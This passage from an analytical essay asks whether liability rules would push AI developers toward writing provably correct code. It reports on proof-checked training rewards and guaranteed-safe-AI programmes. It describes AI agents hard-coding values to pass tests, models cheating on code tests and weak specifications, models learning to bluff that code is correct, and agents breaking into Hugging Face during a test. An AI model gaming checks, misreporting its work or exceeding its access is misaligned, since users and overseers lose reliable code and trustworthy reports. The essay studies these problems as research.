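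Sequent's history is more informative because the company has a paying customer. Its chief executive, Charles Cooper, leads the development of Vyper, a programming language for smart contracts. In 2021, Cooper accidentally introduced a flaw into Vyper's compiler, and in July 2023 attackers used it to take more than $60 million from the exchange Curve and other projects. Ramana Kumar, a former Google DeepMind researcher who had helped build a fully verified compiler, offered to help prove Vyper's compiler correct. This work grew into Sequent, as Dina (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*.

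Curve is Sequent's first customer. Engineers state a rule in plain language, an AI model searches for a proof, and a proof checker called HOL4 accepts or rejects it. For one type of Curve pool, Sequent has proved that no sequence of actions lets a user take more than a set amount from depositors. Balancer had no proved rule covering sequences of actions. Curve's chief executive, Michael Egorov, values being able to re-prove the limit whenever the code changes.

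Liability under the directive can't explain this purchase, because the depositors' losses would be purely economic. Cooper expects demand to spread to banks and governments because AI makes it easier to attack the old code they have long protected by keeping it private. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its proofs about open-source libraries, saying that AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that the usual defences are no longer enough. For now, though, Sequent is concentrating on smart contracts (Tech.eu's *Anthropic backer Jaan Tallinn backs Sequent* (2026)).

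Pramaana comes closest to a liability motive. SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026) reports that the company is starting with tax, medical diagnosis, cybersecurity and financial compliance. Its chief executive, Ranjan Rajagopalan, argues that AI has an "accountability gap", and BriefGlance's *Beyond 'Probably Right'* calls the people who check AI's answers today a "liability shield". But Pramaana mostly proves that answers are correct, for example that a tax calculation follows the rules. A wrong tax bill is another purely economic loss.

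### How to tell the explanations apart

These investments show that people expect to sell proofs. They don't show why customers would buy them, and founders may choose whichever reason appeals most to investors. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of purchases:

| Reason to buy | Where purchases should grow most | What buyers would want proved |
|---|---|---|
| Liability under the directive | Household products sold in the EU | Limits that prevent injury, damage or loss of private data |
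| Fear of attacks | Software exposed to the internet, in any country | Outsiders can't take control or steal money |
| Faster certification | Aircraft, smartcards and other products that need approval | Whatever the regulator accepts in place of tests |
| Less human review | Firms where AI writes most of the code | Whatever reviewers check now |

The most useful observation would compare two groups of European firms that make similar products, one selling to households and the other only to businesses. Both face the same attackers, the same price of proof and the same Cyber Resilience Act, but the directive mostly affects the first. Suppose the share of firms buying proofs rises from 2% to 8% in the household group and from 2% to 6% in the business group. The directive would then explain at most about two of the six percentage points, and the other four would have happened without it. (These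 figures are invented.)

Such a comparison will take several years, because products already on the market stay under the old rules. Direct evidence that liability is creating demand could appear sooner, either in a discount for proofs published by a European product liability insurer or in a contract where a manufacturer cites the directive when it asks a supplier for a proof.

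## Whether AI developers would train for checkable output

If manufacturers began to pay for proofs, AI companies would have a reason to train models to write them. Some developers already do this for reasons unrelated to liability, but demand from liable manufacturers could still affect which properties models are trained to prove and whether they are trained to report what they have left unchecked.

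### Training with a verifiable reward

A common way to train with verifiable rewards, or scores from an automatic check, is a method called GRPO. One round of training on the heating controller's setpoint function works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same task, for example four.
2. A checking program scores each answer, say 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score. If one answer passes, the average is 0.25, so that answer gets +0.75 and the other three get −0.25.
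4. It adjusts the model so that answers with positive numbers become more likely and those with negative numbers become less likely.

If all four answers fail, each gets zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers repeat these steps for many tasks. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), an MIT thesis, estimates that the Dafny verifier ran about 200,000 times during one training run. Nobody can read that many answers, so the model learns whatever the check rewards, including any mistakes the check misses.

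### Tests as the source of the reward

Most training on code checks the output with tests. The faulty setpoint function passes the tests at 20, 45 and −10 degrees, so it would get full marks. A program that just lists the three expected answers and has no rule for any other request would too.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives a larger example in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for less than $20,000. The compiler can build Linux, but according to de Moura it contains fixed values only to pass its tests, so it won't work as well on other programs. The agents weren't being trained at the time, but a reward based on the same tests would have reinforced this behavior.

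*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) measured the problem in 873 recorded repairs from the data used to train one coding model. All the repairs had to pass the project's tests, but 19.4% of the 873 passed while behaving differently from the real fix in a case the bug report described. Better tests would help, but AI models can't yet write them reliably, since 61.9% of the new tests they wrote to close such gaps rejected the correct fix.

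Some of these errors are accidental and happen because the tests don't cover enough cases. Others happen because the agent exploits a leak. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) gives the example of an agent that finds the official fix on the internet and copies it.

Models that learn to cheat in one setting can also cheat in another. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in a simple environment where they could cheat, then gave them more realistic programming tasks. Every model cheated more than before. In the worst case, 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. A customer could therefore receive code that passes the customer's own tests only by cheating, even though the developer never trained the model on those tests.

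### Proof checkers as the source of the reward

A proof checker would reject the faulty setpoint function, because no valid proof can show that it never returns less than 5. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), David Dalrymple argues that this makes a proof checker much harder to game than tests.

But a model can still cheat by changing what it has to prove. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, designed a reward to prevent this. The verifier breaks each task into proof obligations, which are small statements it has to confirm. Slightly simplified, an answer's score is:

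```
share of the obligations proved (between 0 and 1)
  + 2   if everything is proved and the model hasn't cheated
  − 1   if the model changed the specification
  − 3   if the model assumed something it had to prove
```

Suppose the setpoint's specification has three clauses: the result must be at least 5, at most 30, and equal to the request if the request is within those limits. All four answers below would pass the tests at 20, 45 and −10.

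| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| The correct function with a complete proof | 3 |
| The faulty function, which violates one clause of three | 0.67 |
| The faulty function, with the lower limit in the specification changed from 5 to 0 | 0 |
| The faulty function, with an instruction to assume that the result is at least 5 | −2 |

An honest but incomplete answer scores higher than either kind of cheating. Partial credit also lets the model learn from a group of failed answers, as long as some score higher than others.

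After training with this reward, a mid-sized open model wrote fully verified programs for 93.5% of unseen DafnyBench tasks, up from 66.1%. A simple pass-or-fail reward reached only 71.0% under the same conditions, and training the model to imitate finished proofs reduced its success to 53.2%. The model also improved from 17.2% to 36.6% on tasks in Verus, which it had never seen in training. Ma and colleagues reported results for the version of the model that did best on the unseen tasks, which slightly inflates the figures, but the differences are too large for this to explain them.

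These results suggest that an AI model can learn from automatic solvers, because Dafny relies on one and its error messages were detailed enough to produce a graded score. De Moura argues instead that such solvers give a model nothing to learn from because they only accept or reject a program.

A harder experiment used real bugs in Python projects. The model had to repair the project and write a separate, verified program that captured the required behaviour. Training raised the share of verified programs from 76.1% to 88.1%, and the share of repairs that passed the project's hidden tests from 59.6% to 72.5%. The gap between 88.1% and 72.5% suggests that about one bug in six got a valid proof but a failed repair. When the model trained without help from a second model that specialised in proofs, its proofs still improved but its repairs did not clearly improve, so getting better at proofs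 doesn't necessarily improve the product, at least when the proof is about a separate program.

Commercial developers also use proof checkers in training. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) describes how the French company trained the model in two environments. In one, the model had to prove or disprove a mathematical statement and could revise its attempt after reading error messages from Lean, a proof checker. In the other, it edited files and completed unfinished proofs, as a programmer would. Leanstral solved 587 of 672 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, for about $4 each. Mistral estimates that a rival with nearly the same score costs $300 or more per problem.

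### Weak specifications in training

De Moura's claim that a proof "cannot be gamed" is true if the proof is of the right theorem, but Tan's first experiment shows that a proof can be gamed when the theorem is too weak.

The tasks were programming puzzles with specifications in Dafny. During training, the average reward on unseen puzzles rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum. The reward program checked that the model hadn't altered the specification or switched off the verifier. But when Tan read some of the answers, many were suspiciously short. One puzzle was about packing cowbells into boxes, and its specification required only that the answer not be negative:

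```
ensures result >= 0
```

The model returned 0, and the verifier correctly accepted this, but the cowbell program would be useless to anyone. In another puzzle, about the area of a farm, the specification contained a function that calculated the answer, so the model called that function. The model learned little from writing the farm program, but a customer would have no reason to object to it, because it does exactly what the specification describes.

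Tan examined only five puzzles closely, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from weak specifications, though it was probably a lot. Tan then used Claude to rate a larger collection of 2,334 tasks and kept the 1,149 whose specifications seemed faithful and not too easy. In a new run on these tasks, the reward peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%. A larger model that could read the verifier's errors and try up to four times reached 31.1%.

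*Re:Form* (2025) tried to make the model write better specifications itself. Given a program, the model had to describe what the program did. It earned a reward if Dafny confirmed that the description matched the program, and a second reward if the description was logically stronger than a reference version. For example, "the result is between 5 and 30" is stronger than "the result is between 0 and 30", because any result that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. The second reward discourages empty specifications such as "the result is a number".

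It wouldn't help with the faulty setpoint function. The strongest true description of that function includes the fact that a request for 3 degrees gives a setpoint of 3. A model that works only from the code will describe the error as accurately as everything else, so someone still has to say what the function was supposed to do.

### Correct, checkable and honest

A buyer who wants "trustworthy" code could mean at least three things, and training for one doesn't guarantee the others.

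| Target | What it means for the heating controller | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code | The heating keeps the pipes from freezing | Nobody outside the firm can confirm it |
| Output that is easy to check | An outsider can quickly find out whether the setpoint is always at least 5 | The answer may be no |
| Honesty about what is unchecked | The agent reports that it hasn't examined the sensor or the boiler | The code may have errors, and finding them may be difficult |

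The proof experiments rewarded correctness relative to a given specification. This makes the result easy for a machine to check, but a person still has to read the specification. In the benchmark of real Python projects, the median specification has 117 lines, compared with 16 in DafnyBench. Neither Tan nor Ma and colleagues rewarded the model for making the specification easier to read.

Honesty is the hardest of the three to reward, because by definition nobody has checked the part in question. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a simple case. A model sees a Python function that may contain an error. It can answer "correct", which always earns a reward b because tests can't confirm the answer. Or it can answer "buggy" and give an input meant to make the function fail, which earns r if the function does fail. Answering "correct" when the function has an error is a bluff.

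Let p be the share of the model's attempts to expose an error that succeed. On average, an attempt then earns p × r and a bluff earns b, so honesty should pay if:

```
p × r / b > 1
```

Suppose p is 70% and r is 1. If b is 0.8, the ratio is about 0.88 and training favours the bluff. Lowering b to 0.5 raises the ratio to 1.4, so training favours the attempt.

The experiments largely confirmed this. In runs with two coding models, a logic task and school mathematics, models ended up bluffing nearly all the time when the ratio was well below 1, but never when it was above 1. When the ratio was just below 1, some models recovered because training made them better at finding real errors, which raised p. No model recovered when the rewards were random with the same initial average.

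At a ratio of 3, the reward for finding errors was so large that the two coding models recognised only 45% and 52% of the correct programs as correct, and called most of the others buggy. This happened because what a model learns from faulty programs also affects how it judges correct ones.

In the logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov could still read the right answer from the internal activity of a model that had learned to bluff, so the model had the information even when it gave the wrong answer. The models were small and the tasks narrow, so the exact thresholds won't apply to a commercial coding agent, but the incentive is the same. If a developer rewards an agent for writing "I have also checked the sensor code" and never verifies the claim, the agent will probably learn to write it whether or not it is true.

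### Trusting the output instead of its author

Proofs appeal to people who worry about the aims of advanced AI because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. If a sound checker has accepted a proof that the heating controller's setpoint never falls below 5, the code cannot lower it below 5, even if a model wrote that code to sabotage the controller.

In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2025) suggests that companies shouldn't deploy their most powerful models directly. The models would instead write ordinary programs with proofs, a practice Tegmark calls vericoding, and people would run only those programs. Similarly, if a researcher invented a new way to fly a rocket, people would have the method written as software and verify it rather than have the researcher fly the rocket. Finding a program and its proof is hard, but checking the proof is easy, and Tegmark says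 that 300 lines of Python are enough to do it.

The proposal depends on how much of a model's ability a conventional program can capture. Tegmark conjectures that this share grows as models become more intelligent, noting that people, unlike cats, can write down some of what they know. However, nobody has turned a language model's ability to hold a conversation into a program that people can verify.

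In 2024, Dalrymple and others, including Tegmark, proposed a framework, guaranteed safe AI, that applies the same idea to systems that act in the physical world. It has three parts: a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification within that model. For the heating controller, the world model would include the house, the weather and the water in the pipes. The specification might require the chance of a burst pipe in any winter to be below one in 100,000. A proof of this would cover the pipe in the outside wall, which a proof about the setpoint leaves out.

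### What Safeguarded AI has produced

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to put this framework into practice. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, the original aim was to show that AI could be useful in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to help build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through "gatekeepers" that check its output.

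Two of the programme's assumptions failed. AI models improved faster than Dalrymple had expected, so in November 2025 ARIA cancelled its plan to fund a team to train specialised models and moved the £18 million to software tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple now expected AI companies to develop many of the specialised models' abilities anyway. An international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. On this second point, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's website, says that events had falsified the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available.

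The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, and Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director. Its results so far are mostly preparatory. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists mathematicians and computer scientists working on languages for describing the world, specifications and proofs. Some of these projects have ended. A team studying medicine supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built a library of mathematical models.

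By October 2026, ARIA was also funding eight security projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* offers further teams about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build software with machine-checked proofs. Other teams will then try to break the software. These attacks should provide better evidence than the proofs alone, since attackers can look for whatever the specifications leave out.

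Tegmark's group has helped build the vericoding benchmark and is working with a non-profit to verify the messaging app Signal. So far, these programmes have produced tools, benchmarks and projects in progress, but they haven't shown that people can safely use an AI system they don't trust in an important business.

### Objections and replies

Most requests to a coding model don't come with a formal specification. A customer might ask for an app that is "easier to use", which can't be stated as a theorem. A model can propose a specification, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying AI agents' plans, found that translations from ordinary language usually have the right form but often the wrong meaning. It warns that proofs based on them could give false assurance.

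Mistral's experience shows how difficult it is to guess what a programmer intended. The company had Leanstral read the code of 57 open-source projects, infer what each was supposed to do and look for violations. Leanstral reported 47 violations, of which 11 were genuine bugs, five of them new. More than three quarters of the reports were false alarms.

Supporters reply that people can check specifications and that many products can share the same one, but this works much better for components like compression libraries than for finished products.

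*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, questions the world models that guaranteed safe AI needs. It compares them to the models that structural engineers use to estimate what a bridge can bear, but points out that guaranteed safe AI goes far beyond these by aiming for very strong guarantees. A collaborator of Tegmark's replied in the comments that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be proved. A heating firm could design its own controller this way, but it can't redesign the old houses where customers install it.

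Another objection is that proofs about a model's code show nothing about how the model will behave in its other work. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while carrying out a test, and delivering perfect code with valid proofs would not have prevented the break-in. Tegmark's answer is to let the model write programs but not act. But coding agents already run commands and read private files, and customers use them because they can do these things.

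A more modest reply is that better rewards might produce better-behaved models. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* cites research in which models that learned to game coding tasks went on to misbehave in other ways. If that finding holds, replacing weak tests with proofs could remove one cause of bad behaviour. This is plausible, but models could learn the same habit by exploiting weak specifications. The proof experiments can't settle the question because they measured only how well the models did on other verification tasks.

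Developers may also train for whatever is easiest to certify. In Tan's first run, the model earned partial credit for code that compiled without a valid proof, and it shifted towards writing short templates that compiled. An AI company could similarly advertise how much of its output is "verified" while proving only that the code doesn't crash. Large customers can prevent this by specifying the property they want proved, but households can't, so they depend on the manufacturer to choose well.

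### Who should check the proofs

De Moura argues that the company that supplies the AI shouldn't also supply the verification, because it would have a conflict of interest. He says the checker should be a few thousand lines of open-source code that no single company controls, and that other programmers should rewrite it in different languages so users can compare the results. De Moura leads the development of Lean and would benefit if people followed this advice, but the advice applies equally to other proof checkers.

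The conflict of interest is easy to avoid for the proof itself. Claude wrote Anthropic's no-crash proofs, but they were checked with Rocq, which other people develop and anyone can run. The conflict is more serious for the specification and the list of assumptions, because no checker can establish whether they are adequate. A company that sells both the code and a "verified" label earns more if the specification is easy to meet. The housing company with 10,000 heating controllers should therefore write the specification itself or pay someone independent to do it.

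Model training gives buyers another reason to want a separate checker. A model that has submitted hundreds of thousands of proofs to one program might learn to exploit a bug in it, just as models learn to exploit weak tests. False proofs would then pass both in training and in use. A checker that someone else wrote would probably not have the same bug. This is an inference, but the precaution costs the buyer very little.

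Ammann argues that a proof is useful only if other people are willing to act on it. A regulator or customer needs good reason to believe that the proof applies to the system they are evaluating. The supplier may also want to keep the code secret, and Ammann suggests that cryptographic methods could let others check a claim without seeing the private details. These methods still need to be adapted to large proofs.

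### Whether the demand would reach AI developers

Liability would affect an AI developer mainly through what its customers are willing to pay, because the firm that ships the product would bear most of the cost.

The extra revenue from selling checkable output may be small. As an invented example, suppose an AI company earns €10 billion a year from coding tools, makers of household products in the EU account for 2% of this, and they would pay 10% more for a model that reliably supplies proofs. The company would earn an extra €20 million a year, roughly the amount that ARIA had set aside to train specialised models. That could pay for a useful product, but it would hardly change the priorities of a company with €10 billion in sales.

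A small market might still be enough, because another firm can train a specialized model without starting from scratch. Ma and colleagues started from an open model with 35 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On DafnyBench, their trained model scored within about four percentage points of Claude Opus 4.7, a much more general commercial model. American caps on malpractice damages affected medical device inventors in a similarly indirect way.

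More importantly, developers have other reasons to train for proofs. Dalrymple says that leading AI companies want new and difficult training tasks, and a proof checker can grade any number of attempts automatically. Mistral's announcement emphasises mathematics and hidden bugs, and doesn't mention liability. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote verified programs for 97.6% of the DafnyBench tasks without the special training that Ma and colleagues gave their model. ARIA, a public funder with £18 million to spend, dropped a programme it had already designed because it expected the ability to arrive without its money. A few thermostat makers will probably make little difference either.

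Liability could affect a model's honesty more than its ability to complete proofs. A general AI company has many reasons to teach a model to complete proofs, but fewer to teach it to list everything the proofs leave out, since a long list makes the product look worse. The manufacturer has good reason to want that list because it pays for floods caused by the unproved parts. It could ask for the list in the contract, test it by planting known errors outside the proof, and pay less when the agent claims to have checked something it hasn't. An AI developer could use the same planted errors in training, which would let a program score part of a claim that otherwise couldn't be checked.
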